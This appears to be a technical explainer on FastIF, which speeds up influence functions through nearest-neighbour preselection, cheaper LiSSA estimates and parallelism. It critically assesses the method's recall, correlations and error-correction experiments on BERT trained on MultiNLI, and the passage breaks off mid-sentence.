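# FastIF: faster influence functions through nearest-neighbour preselection

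## What is an influence function, and why is it slow to compute?

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. If a language classifier mislabels a pair of sentences, for example, its developer may want to know which of several hundred thousand labelled training pairs contributed most to the mistake, either to repair the data or to understand the model. Influence functions are one of the older tools for this. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations that most affected a fitted model, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their procedure is slow on large models and datasets. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) presents a set of changes, called FastIF, that makes it about 80 times faster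 on a language classifier.

### From retraining to a formula

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train the model on all the data, train it again without that example, and compare the two models' losses on the test example. This is called leave-one-out retraining. Ranking a training set of 390,000 examples this way takes 390,000 retrainings, one for each example.

An influence function replaces the removal with a very small change of weight. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R. Now give one training example z a little extra weight ε, so that the new parameters θ̂_ε minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

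∇R(θ̂_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂_ε) = 0

If ε is small, θ̂_ε lies close to θ̂. Call the difference Δ. Since ∇R(θ̂) is zero, a first-order expansion turns ∇R(θ̂_ε) into HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters. That leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). The test loss changes by its own gradient times Δ. Dividing by ε gives Koh and Liang's formula:

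I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −I(z, z_test)/n, which can be computed without retraining the model.

The rightmost factor, ∇L(z), gives the direction and strength of the training example's pull on the parameters. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient and little influence, while an outlier with high loss has a lot. The factor H⁻¹ accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists that pull, so the parameters move little in directions where the loss surface curves steeply and a long way in directions where it is flat. The last factor, ∇L(z_test), converts this movement into a change in loss on the test example.

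A positive value means that extra weight on z would raise the test loss. FastIF calls such examples harmful and those with negative values helpful. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an earlier application to language models, uses the opposite sign convention.

Koh and Liang also checked whether a plain similarity search would do as well, a comparison that matters for FastIF because FastIF uses one to shortlist candidates. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image with the test image's label came out as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful. With H⁻¹ in place, many of the harmful images turned out to share the test image's label. Similarity between raw pixels missed them. (FastIF compares features taken from the trained model, which is a better basis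 than pixels.)

### Why s_test comes first

Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters. For the 14.7 million trainable parameters in FastIF's experiments, H would have about 2 × 10¹⁴ entries, some 860 terabytes at four bytes each. Nobody computes it. Koh and Liang instead group the factors so that the expensive part involves only the test example:

s_test = H⁻¹ ∇L(z_test), and then I(z, z_test) = −s_test · ∇L(z)

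s_test is a single vector, as long as the parameter list. Once it is available, each training example costs one gradient and one dot product. Grouping the factors the other way, with H⁻¹ applied to each training gradient, would mean solving the hard problem 390,000 times to rank the training set for a single test example.

To estimate s_test, Koh and Liang borrowed LiSSA, an algorithm that Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed for training convex models. It rests on a series for the inverse of a matrix, H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, where I on its own is the identity matrix. With v = ∇L(z_test), the series becomes a recursion:

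x_0 = v, x_j = v + (I − H) x_(j−1)

Each step needs only the product of H with a vector. Standard software can compute this product without building H, using about as much computation as a gradient requires.

In one dimension, take H = 0.5 and v = 1, so the exact value of H⁻¹v is 1/0.5 = 2. The recursion gives 1, then 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, then 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, then 1.875. The error halves at each step. If a training example has gradient 0.2, its influence is −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. The example is helpful, and removing it from a training set of 1,000 should raise the test loss by about 0.0004.

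In practice, computing even one product with the full H is too slow, because H averages over the whole training set. Each step therefore estimates H from a random batch of B training examples. A run has J iterations, and the results of T runs can be averaged to reduce the noise from random batches. Koh and Liang used batches of one example, 5,000 iterations and ten runs on a logistic regression with 55,000 training images, and found that even one run was enough to identify the most influential images. According to Guo and colleagues, the usual practice by 2020 was one run with the largest batch that fit on the GPU.

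The recursion does not always converge. In one dimension, each step multiplies the error by 1 − H, so it converges only if H is between 0 and 2. With H = 3, the sequence goes 1, −1, 3, −5, with the swings growing at each step. With H = −0.5, it grows without limit, though the true answer is −2. With H = 0.01, it converges to 100, but after a hundred steps it has only reached about 64. For matrices, Agarwal and colleagues require H to be positive definite, meaning all its eigenvalues (its curvatures along its principal directions) are above zero, and to have norm at most 1, so that no eigenvalue exceeds 1.

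To meet this condition, users add a damping term λ to the diagonal of H, which raises small or negative eigenvalues, and multiply the result by a scale factor α small enough to bring the largest eigenvalue under 1. They correct for α at the end. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, notes that LiSSA still often takes thousands of iterations to give accurate results. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, showed that the recursion is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function, with α as the step size. According to their analysis, even with a correct α, the recursion can fail to converge if the batch is too small, because curvature on a few examples may be much sharper than the average. They considered the required batch size modest for the models they examined. At one level of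 damping, they recommended at least 150 steps for a small image classifier and 2,000 for the language model Mistral 7B.

### Where the two hours go

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a pre-trained language model, on MultiNLI, a dataset with about 390,000 training pairs of English sentences. Each pair has a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They froze the first nine layers to save computation, which left 14.7 million trainable parameters, but finding the most influential training examples for one test example still took more than two hours.

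Most of that time is spent searching the training set. Each dot product with s_test needs the gradient of a different training example, so the work grows in proportion to the dataset. At 18 milliseconds per example, 390,000 examples take about two hours. Estimating s_test usually takes minutes, which is a small share of the total here, but that time remains however few training examples are scored. FastIF's third criticism is that existing implementations ran serially. The iterations within one LiSSA run have to be serial, since each starts from the result of the last, but repeated runs are independent and can be done in parallel, as can the training gradients.

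Two hours is tolerable for a single prediction, but a study of 100 predictions would take more than eight days on the same hardware, and correcting a model through repeated rounds of attribution would be infeasible. Guo and colleagues point out that earlier work, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, had already used a smaller model and dataset because influence functions took so much computation.

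### What the formula assumes

The derivation above assumes that the training gradient is exactly zero at θ̂, meaning that training reached a minimum, and that H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. Logistic regression with a regularisation penalty meets both conditions, but deep networks generally meet neither. Developers stop training early, and the loss surface of a large network has flat directions, where H has no inverse, and directions that curve downward.

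Koh and Liang knew this and tested it. On logistic regression, the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining. For a convolutional network that had only 2,616 parameters and had not converged, they added damping and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted changes and those from retraining.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence scores with retraining across a range of architectures and found that the scores were less accurate for larger networks. On the digit dataset MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 for the small convolutional network and 0.24 for ResNet-50, a much deeper one. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, often made a large difference. On a network small enough to compute H exactly, rank correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 without it. But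 on the image dataset CIFAR-10, some deep networks scored better without weight decay. Accuracy also varied with the choice of test image. FastIF speeds up this same formula, so it has the same errors. Guo and colleagues trained with weight decay, as Basu and colleagues recommended.

Basu and colleagues got their worst result on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. Correlations for two test images were below 0.15. This result is also their hardest to interpret, because training the original model for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one of those test images by 0.679. A change that large hides the effect of removing one training image in 1.2 million, so the retraining benchmark may have been as much at fault as the influence scores.

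In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021) trained small image classifiers several times, changing only the random initialisation, the order of the data or the batch size, and compared the influence scores from each pair of runs. On MNIST, across initialisations, the scores correlated at 0.023 for influence functions and 0.043 for leave-one-out retraining, the benchmark itself. The top tenth of examples agreed somewhat better, with an overlap of 26% for influence functions, against 10% by chance. These were easy two-class problems with accuracy of at least 95%, where removing one example of about a thousand probably changes very little, so the figures may exaggerate the instability on harder tasks. Even so, an example's measured influence depended more on the training run than on the dataset.

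### A different target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked where the mismatch with retraining comes from, and split it into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, while leave-one-out retraining starts afresh and may settle in a different minimum.
- **Proximity gap.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, which ordinary retraining does not have.
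- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, retraining also picks up the effect of training for longer.
- **Linearisation error.** The formula extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change of weight to a full removal.
- **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate s_test.

The first three dominated in every neural network they tried, including a small transformer language model. Bae and colleagues therefore proposed a target that builds those three in, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the trained parameters θ_s and minimises

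(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, x_i), f(θ_s, x_i)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here f(θ, x_i) is the model's output on training input x_i, and the Bregman divergence D measures how far that output has moved from the trained model's output. The middle term pushes the model away from fitting z. In effect, the PBRF is the result of making the model forget z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were.

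The table gives the correlations that Bae and colleagues found on MNIST between influence scores and the change in test loss under each target.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

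Each figure is based on only 20 removed examples, and the rank correlations with the PBRF are lower in places (0.52 for LeNet), but the contrast is still very large. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that they accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people had assumed. This diagnosis is persuasive, though some of the agreement follows from how the PBRF is defined, since it shares the formula's starting point and damping. The PBRF may suit a developer who wants to find mislabelled data, but not one who wants to know what a model trained from scratch without the example would have done.

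These studies date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly concern image classifiers that are tiny by present standards. Later work largely takes their findings into account. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined the fragility experiments and the metrics behind them, and regarded the cause as still unclear. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the PBRF as its target and replaced H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues under the usual loss functions. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also presents the PBRF as a classical remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice.

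In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat a trained model as one draw from the distribution of models that random training could produce, and ask how removing an example shifts that distribution. Under their assumptions, which do not include convexity, the classical formula approximates this shift, which may explain why it works as often as it does. Leave-one-out retraining, meanwhile, is now less trusted. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note that it is sensitive to random variation between training runs and tends to miss the effects of groups of examples.

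## How does FastIF speed up the search, and what accuracy does it lose?

FastIF keeps Koh and Liang's formula but speeds up its computation in three ways. It scores only a shortlist of training examples, uses less computation for s_test, and spreads the remaining work over several GPUs. The shortlist saves the most time but also loses the most accuracy, because examples left out of it never receive a score.

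### Choosing candidates by similarity

For each test example, FastIF first finds the k training examples whose features are closest to its own by Euclidean distance, ‖f(x) − f(x_test)‖, where f(x) is the feature vector of input x. The features are the numbers that the trained classifier computes in its final layer before it assigns a label, 768 of them for BERT-base. FastIF then performs the slow step, computing the gradient and its dot product with s_test, only for these k examples. Guo and colleagues mostly set k to 1,000 or 10,000, out of about 390,000 training examples.

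The search takes little computation because a training example's features don't depend on the test example. A developer can compute them once and store them in about 1.2 gigabytes, at four bytes per number. Storing every training gradient instead would take about 23 terabytes, because each gradient has 14.7 million numbers. FastIF searches the stored features with FAISS, an open-source library for fast nearest-neighbour search.

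The choice of layer matters. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that distances between raw inputs describe the data more than the model. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) checked, for 1,000 test images, how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. On CIFAR-10, the labels matched for 33% of images with features from the first layer and 88% with features from the last. This supports FastIF's use of final-layer features, although sharing the predicted label is a much weaker property than having influenced the prediction.

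### A cheaper s_test

Guo and colleagues looked for faster LiSSA settings than the usual single run with large batches. On eight MultiNLI examples, they varied the batch size B from 1 to 128, the number of iterations J from 700 to 1,300, and the number of averaged runs T from 1 to 4. Larger batches and more iterations reduced the error but took longer. Estimates with B = 1 were noisier, but averaging four runs made up for the added noise. If the runs' errors are independent, averaging four of them halves the typical error. They chose B = 1, with J between 1,000 and 2,000 and T between 1 and 4.

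FastIF measures error as the distance from the estimate produced by its most compute-intensive setting, because nobody can compute the exact s_test for a model of this size. This comparison would not reveal an error common to all the settings, such as one caused by stopping the recursion too early. Klochkov and Liu warn that small batches can prevent the recursion from converging, and this concern is strongest at B = 1.

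Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, attribute much of LiSSA's inaccuracy to random sampling. They used influence functions to make an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and scored how well it forgot that class and kept its accuracy on the others. Random sampling needed 1,300 training images to reach its best score, which a sampler that picked images according to the model's class probabilities matched with 900. The advantage shrank as the number of images grew, and in their overall comparison the scores were close, at 0.869 for random sampling and 0.881 for the better sampler, each with a standard deviation of 0.012.

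Taking more samples improved random sampling here, and FastIF already does this, drawing between 1,000 and 8,000 random examples per test example, depending on J and T. But the evidence is indirect, because removing a whole class depends on the combined effect of thousands of images, and an estimate good enough for that may still rank individual examples poorly.

### One exchange between GPUs

Small batches also suit parallel hardware. If several GPUs shared the batches of a single LiSSA run, they would have to combine their results at every iteration. With 14.7 million parameters, that would mean exchanging a vector of about 59 megabytes a thousand times or more. FastIF instead does a complete run on each GPU. The GPUs exchange results only once, to average their estimates of s_test, and can then divide the candidates for scoring.

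The table shows the time per test example as Guo and colleagues added each change, with k = 1,000. The original time was at least two hours, and the speed-ups are calculated from exactly two hours, so they are lower bounds.

| Configuration | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Standard influence functions | over 120 | 1 |
| With kNN preselection | 10.93 | 11 |
| With preselection and cheaper s_test | 3.13 | 38 |
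| With both, in parallel | 1.46 | 82 |

FastIF's headline 80-fold speed-up, shown in the last row, comes partly from using extra GPUs. On the same hardware as the original procedure, the speed-up is about 38-fold.

Without parallelization, raising k from 1,000 to 10,000 adds nearly four minutes, or about 0.025 seconds per extra candidate. At that rate, scoring 1,000 candidates takes about 25 seconds. Subtracting those 25 seconds from the times in the table leaves about 10.5 minutes for s_test at the standard settings and about 2.7 minutes at the faster ones.

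Once the shortlist is small, computing s_test takes nearly all of the time, 96% with the standard settings and 87% with the faster ones. Cutting the shortlist from 1,000 candidates to 100 would save only 22 seconds. With the faster settings, scoring takes longer than computing s_test only above about 6,500 candidates.

### How many influential examples the shortlist misses

Guo and colleagues tested preselection on 100 MultiNLI examples, half of which the model had classified correctly. For each one they ran influence functions over the whole training set, took the m most influential examples (with m set to 10, 100 and 1,000), and counted how many of them the nearest-neighbour search had kept:

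recall = (number of the top m among the k candidates) / m

Close to 60% of the examples with the largest influence, whether helpful or harmful, were among the nearest 50,000, and about 20% were among the nearest 5,000. This is much better than chance, but a shortlist of 50,000, about an eighth of the training set, still misses about two in five of these examples.

The headline speed-up uses k = 1,000. The nearest 1,000 examples are all among the nearest 5,000, so recall at k = 1,000 cannot be above 20% and is probably lower. (Guo and colleagues' list of tested values includes 10,000 but not 5,000, so the 20% may belong to a slightly different k. The bound holds either way.)

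These figures and the timings together give an estimate of how much longer the search takes for better recall. The times below assume the faster s_test, no parallel processing and 0.025 seconds per candidate.

| Candidates (k) | Recall | Recall by chance | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | at most 20% | 0.3% | 3.1 | 38 |
| 5,000 | about 20% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 25 |
| 50,000 | about 60% | 13% | 24 | 5 |

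Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 5,000 adds less than two minutes. Finding most of the influential examples takes far longer and reduces the speed-up to about fivefold.

Recall also depended on whether the model's prediction was correct. For correct predictions, the search found the most harmful training examples more reliably than the most helpful ones. For wrong predictions, it found the most helpful ones more reliably. Guo and colleagues suggest that wrong predictions tend to have a few very helpful training examples and many moderately harmful ones, which may make the helpful ones easier to find. All of these figures are measured against the full influence scores, which are assumed to be correct.

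### Why a close neighbour can have little influence

Poché and colleagues treat similar examples and influential examples as two different kinds of explanation. Similar examples are the ones that the model places near the test example, while influential examples are the ones that bend its decision boundary. Logistic regression shows how the two can come apart. With labels y of +1 or −1, Koh and Liang's formula becomes

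I = −y_test · y · r_test · r · (x_testᵀ H⁻¹ x)

where r is the training example's residual, meaning one minus the probability that the model gives to its correct label, and r_test is the same quantity for the test example. The term in brackets measures similarity, adjusted for the Hessian. A similarity search ignores r altogether.

Take a model with one feature x, the parameter θ = 1 and, for simplicity, H = 1. A test example has x = 4.5 and the label −1. The model gives 99% probability to +1, so it is badly wrong and r_test is 0.99. Compare two training examples:

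- **The close one** has x = 4.6 and the label +1. The model already fits it almost perfectly, with a residual of 0.01. Its influence is 0.99 × 0.01 × 4.5 × 4.6, or about +0.2, which makes it slightly harmful.
- **The distant one** has x = 1.4 and the label −1. The model gets it wrong, with a residual of 0.8. Its influence is −0.99 × 0.8 × 4.5 × 1.4, or about −5.0, which makes it very helpful.

The distant example has about 24 times as much influence, and a search for the nearest neighbour discards it.

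The same thing can happen in a deep classifier, because an example that the model fits almost perfectly has a very small gradient, however similar it is to the test example. A well-trained classifier fits most of its training data closely, so many of a test example's nearest neighbours are likely to have very small gradients.

### Why the correlations are so high

FastIF's scores still correlate almost perfectly with the full influence scores. On 20 test examples with k = 1,000, the Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, was 99.8%. The rank correlations, which compare only the order of the scores, were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.9% (Kendall). A Kendall correlation of 96.9% means the two methods put about 98% of pairs in the same order. The results were nearly identical with k = 10,000.

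These correlations are compatible with a recall of 20% or less because FastIF scores only its candidates. Guo and colleagues do not state which examples they compared, but they almost certainly used only the candidates. If they had included all 390,000 training examples and counted each discarded one as zero, nearly all of FastIF's scores would have been tied, and the Spearman correlation could not have been higher than about 0.09.

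FastIF and the full method calculate the same training gradients for the candidates and differ only in s_test, so the high correlations are good evidence that the faster s_test is accurate enough for ranking, at least compared with the standard estimate. But they provide no information about the examples that preselection removed, and a shortlist of 1,000 random examples might well have produced correlations just as high.

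### Removing examples and retraining

Guo and colleagues also ran a test that does not assume the full influence scores are correct. They removed between 1 and 100 training examples at a time, chosen by FastIF, by full influence functions or at random, then retrained the model and measured how the loss changed. They did this for ten test examples, five that the model had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified.

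Removing helpful training examples generally raised the loss on the test example, and removing harmful ones lowered it. Removing the examples selected by FastIF had effects similar to removing those selected by the full method, and both generally worked better than random removal. Removing a single example had little effect, as expected with 390,000 training examples, but the effect grew as more were removed.

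This is the best evidence that preselection does little damage in practice, despite the low recall. One possible explanation is that many training examples have nearly as much influence as the top ones, so FastIF finds adequate substitutes for those it misses. Another is that the full scores predict the effects of retraining poorly, so losing some of the top-ranked examples matters less.

The test may also have been too small to detect a difference, since each average covers only five test examples and retraining adds random variation. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) interpret the same results as a sign that preselection can even be beneficial, but averages over five examples are not enough to support that. The small sample is understandable, because covering every combination of method, test example and number of removals once would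 take about 450 retrainings.

The experiment also did not test removing the nearest neighbours without using influence scores, so it cannot show how much the scores add to the similarity search.

Yadav and Chaudhuri compared the two ways of selecting training examples on image classifiers. They removed between 1 and 20 training images, chosen either as nearest neighbours in the final layer or by influence score, and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, both methods changed the predicted label for 19% to 23% of test images. On MNIST, removing neighbours changed the predicted label for at most 1% of test images, and removing influential images changed none.

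Yadav and Chaudhuri's results don't show that similarity works as well as influence. To save computation, they looked for influential images in a random subsample of 1,000, so they would have missed nearly all of the most influential ones. They suggest this subsampling as the reason the two methods gave similar results. They also computed influence for the last layer only.

A more basic problem with the CIFAR-10 figures is that most of the changed predictions probably came from retraining itself. Removing a single neighbour changed 21% of predictions, and removing 20 changed no more. The average loss on the test images also fell, although removing similar examples should have raised it. Yadav and Chaudhuri did not report a baseline with random images removed, which would have shown how many changes came from retraining.

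### When a partial list is enough

People usually defend preselection by arguing that few users need a score for every training example. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the aim is normally to retrieve some influential examples for a given prediction, and that a low-compute search over final-layer features is a standard way to narrow down the candidates. A developer who wants a few training examples that helped to produce an error can tolerate low recall as long as the examples FastIF returns are influential, and the retraining results suggest that they are.

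The defence does not apply to tasks that need a complete list. With k = 1,000, a developer who wants to remove every training example behind a harmful behaviour would miss most of them. Even if the shortlist contains no strongly harmful examples, the training set may still contain some. Some projects need a score for every example. Guo and colleagues cite an effort to filter harmful examples out of more than 380,000 synthetic ones, for which influence functions could take over eight hours. They leave extending FastIF to such cases for future work.

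## Can influential examples explain and correct a model's errors?

Once a search took minutes instead of hours, Guo and colleagues could compute influence scores for hundreds of test examples. They used the scores to explain a classifier's predictions and correct its errors, mostly on the BERT model trained on MultiNLI.

The main test set for errors in FastIF was HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). HANS tests for three shortcuts that a model can learn when it judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the lexical overlap shortcut, the model accepts any second sentence built from the words of the first, such as "The lawyer thanked the judge" from "The lawyer was thanked by the judge". With the subsequence shortcut, it accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, such as "The lawyer slept" from "The senator near the lawyer slept".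 With the constituent shortcut, it accepts any complete grammatical unit of the first sentence, such as "The train left" from "If the train left, the guests walked". Models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS.

The correction experiments also use two other datasets, ANLI and Amazon-WILDS. ANLI has the same task as MultiNLI, but people wrote its examples to fool existing models. Amazon-WILDS contains product reviews, and its test set comes from a different distribution than its training set.

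### Predicting what the classifier will do

Guo and colleagues judged explanations by simulatability, which normally means how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They replaced the person with a second model, the simulator:

1. Train the simulator on the classifier's training inputs, with the classifier's predictions as the labels.
2. For a test example, measure the simulator's loss against the classifier's prediction.
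3. Fine-tune the simulator on one training example that influenced the classifier's loss on that test example.
4. Measure the simulator's loss again. If it has fallen, the training example counts as a good explanation.

FastIF used 20 test examples, half of which the classifier had got wrong. For each, it compared fine-tuning the simulator on the most helpful training examples, the most harmful ones, and random examples from each of the three labels, at 50 learning rates. Fine-tuning on helpful examples improved the simulator's predictions when the classifier was right, and fine-tuning on harmful examples improved them when it was wrong. Both generally had more effect than fine-tuning on random examples.

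Much of this follows from the definition of influence. When the classifier is right, its prediction is the true label, and helpful examples are those expected to lower the loss on that label. When it is wrong, harmful examples raise the loss on the true label, which usually makes the wrong label more likely. But the experiment confirms that influence scores also hold for a near-copy of the classifier, and for a real gradient step, although they are defined for a tiny change in a training example's weight.

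The simulator result is weaker evidence that influential examples explain a model's predictions to people. Nobody read the examples, and the simulator was tested only on the example for which they had been selected. Choosing between helpful and harmful examples also requires knowing whether the model's prediction was right. Guo and colleagues also didn't compare influential examples with plain nearest neighbours, which might have helped the simulator as much.

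### A few strong links and many weak ones

To see how training and test examples interact, Guo and colleagues drew graphs linking each test example to its 1,000 shortlisted training examples. They used 100 wrong predictions from MultiNLI and 100 from each of the three HANS subsets, so each group has 100,000 links. The table shows the links for the model trained on MultiNLI. Strength is the average size of the influence score, in units of 0.1, and can be compared only within a row.

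| Wrong predictions from | Helpful links | Harmful links | Helpful strength | Harmful strength | Ratio of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 5% | 95% | 8.66 | 0.34 | 25 |
| HANS, subsequence | 8% | 92% | 9.34 | 0.66 | 14 |
| HANS, constituent | 29% | 71% | 4.65 | 1.79 | 2.6 |
| MultiNLI | 27% | 73% | 136.89 | 44.19 | 3.1 |

On the first two HANS subsets, a few training examples would help a great deal, while most others would do slight harm. The contrast is much smaller on the constituent subset. Guo and colleagues concluded that a few critical examples might be enough to improve the model on HANS.

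The helpful and harmful totals, each calculated as the number of links times their average strength, are closer to each other than the averages are. The helpful total is larger by about a third for lexical overlap and by less in the other rows. Some balance is expected because the gradients of all training examples sum to zero at a minimum of the training loss, so their influence scores on any test example also sum to zero.

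The graphs also leave out the many influential examples that preselection missed. For wrong predictions, these were more often harmful than helpful, so the graphs may exaggerate the contrast. Guo and colleagues used the contrast to explain the uneven recall, but the uneven recall could have produced part of the contrast.

Training examples tended to have similar effects across the test groups. Among those shortlisted for two HANS subsets, the average influences on the two subsets correlated at 0.99. Between HANS and MultiNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.92. In a separate model trained on HANS itself, the lexical overlap examples had the most influence on all three subsets. This makes sense, since the other two shortcuts are special cases of lexical overlap.

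### Correcting errors by fine-tuning

Helpful examples suggest a simple repair, which is to train the model on them a little more. Guo and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the target test set.
2. Draw ten labelled examples, the anchors, from the matching validation set.
3. Use FastIF to find ten training examples that are helpful for the anchors.
4. Take one gradient step on those ten examples, with a learning rate of 0.0001.
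5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten rounds are complete, with new anchors and new influence scores each time.
6. Measure the accuracy again.

They ran the whole procedure three times for each setting, and ran it with harmful examples, random examples and the anchors themselves for comparison.

The justification comes from the influence formula. Giving example z extra weight ε moves the trained parameters by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z), while a gradient step with learning rate η moves them by −η ∇L(z). If η were a matrix proportional to H⁻¹, the step would approximate retraining with more weight on z. Computing H⁻¹ at every step takes too much computation, so Guo and colleagues used an ordinary learning rate.

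FastIF selects examples by a score that includes the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, but a small ordinary gradient step on an example z changes the anchors' loss by −η ∇L(anchor) · ∇L(z), which does not include H⁻¹. A step on an example that FastIF scores as helpful can therefore still raise the anchors' loss. This weakens the argument for the procedure, so only experiments can show whether it works.

The table gives the average gains in accuracy, in percentage points. In the first three rows, the model had been trained on MultiNLI.

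| Helpful examples from | Tested on | Gain | Gain beyond fine-tuning on the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (original training data) | HANS | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| HANS (new data) | HANS | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| ANLI (new data) | ANLI | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Amazon-WILDS (original training data) | Amazon-WILDS | little change | little change |

The last column is the fairer measure because the method requires labelled anchors from the target distribution, up to 100 over ten rounds, and a developer who has these could just fine-tune on them. Fine-tuning on the anchors alone gained about three points on HANS and one on ANLI. The search for helpful examples accounted for a little less than half of the total gain on HANS and nearly two thirds on ANLI.

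Examples from MultiNLI, the original training data, helped on HANS almost as much as examples from HANS itself. MultiNLI evidently contained examples that could counteract the model's shortcuts, but the model had not learned enough from them. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered accuracy, but by less than fine-tuning on helpful examples raised it, as expected from the graphs.

However, accuracy on the lexical overlap subset did not improve with the original training data. The loss on that subset fell, so the model gave more probability to the correct labels, but not enough to change its answers. If the 5.8 points are an average over the three subsets, the other two must have gained nearly nine points on average.

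On Amazon-WILDS, Guo and colleagues used 50 anchors and 50 helpful examples per round but saw little improvement. Fine-tuning on the anchors also had little effect, so they suspected that the anchors did not represent the test set well. If so, better influence scores would not have helped.

### Why influence fades after a few steps

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, give a theoretical reason to prefer short fine-tuning to retraining. They compared two training runs that start from the same parameters and see the same batches in the same order, except that one run gives some examples slightly different weight, ε. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. Under certain smoothness conditions, with constants A and C, the distance between the two runs' parameters is at most

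C ε S (1 + e^(2AS))

Because of the exponential term, a tiny difference in a training example's weight can grow into a large difference in parameters, and the linear approximation behind influence functions then fails. The parameters of a BERT model and an image classifier did move apart exponentially, so the bound was not far too pessimistic in those cases.

Schioppa and colleagues tested this by reducing the weight of each of 32 training examples in turn, continuing training, and comparing the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then quickly fell to around zero. For the image classifier, it was never high and fell more slowly. They concluded that influence scores can predict the effect of only a limited number of fine-tuning steps. FastIF's procedure stays within that limit because it takes one step and then computes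 new scores.

FastIF also tested correcting one wrong prediction at a time, with up to 50 fine-tuning steps. One version took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction and changed their labels to the correct answer. The other used the 50 examples that most opposed it, with their labels unchanged. The baseline relabelled random training examples that had the wrongly predicted label.

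On SST2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative, both versions corrected far more errors than the baseline. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average, and training on opposing examples did not work. An example that opposes "cat" does not necessarily support "dog", and only 54% of the opposing examples had the correct label. FastIF's corrections on HANS involved only two classes, so its gains may not carry over to tasks with many classes.

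Correcting one prediction can also change others. To measure this, Schioppa and colleagues counted how many predictions on 50 held-out examples stayed the same, but they did not separate examples similar to the corrected one from unrelated ones. Some changes among similar examples would be welcome, since a good correction should fix related errors too.

### Finding mislabelled training data

Correcting a model's predictions leaves any mislabelled examples in its training set. To find them, a developer needs to rank all the training data, and a shortlist of neighbours for one test example is no use for that.

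Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, built on the common approach of scoring every training example by its average influence on a small reference set with clean labels. They found that influence between examples of different classes was mostly close to zero and about equally likely to be positive or negative, so averaging over all classes adds noise. Their method averages the influence on each class separately, then ranks each training example by its most harmful class average. They reasoned that a mislabelled example does most damage to the class it really belongs to.

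Part of their explanation concerns the last layer of the network, where the dot product of two examples' gradients is the product of their output errors times the product of their features. Suppose there are c classes and the model gives probability α to each example's label, with the rest spread evenly. The output-error term is then

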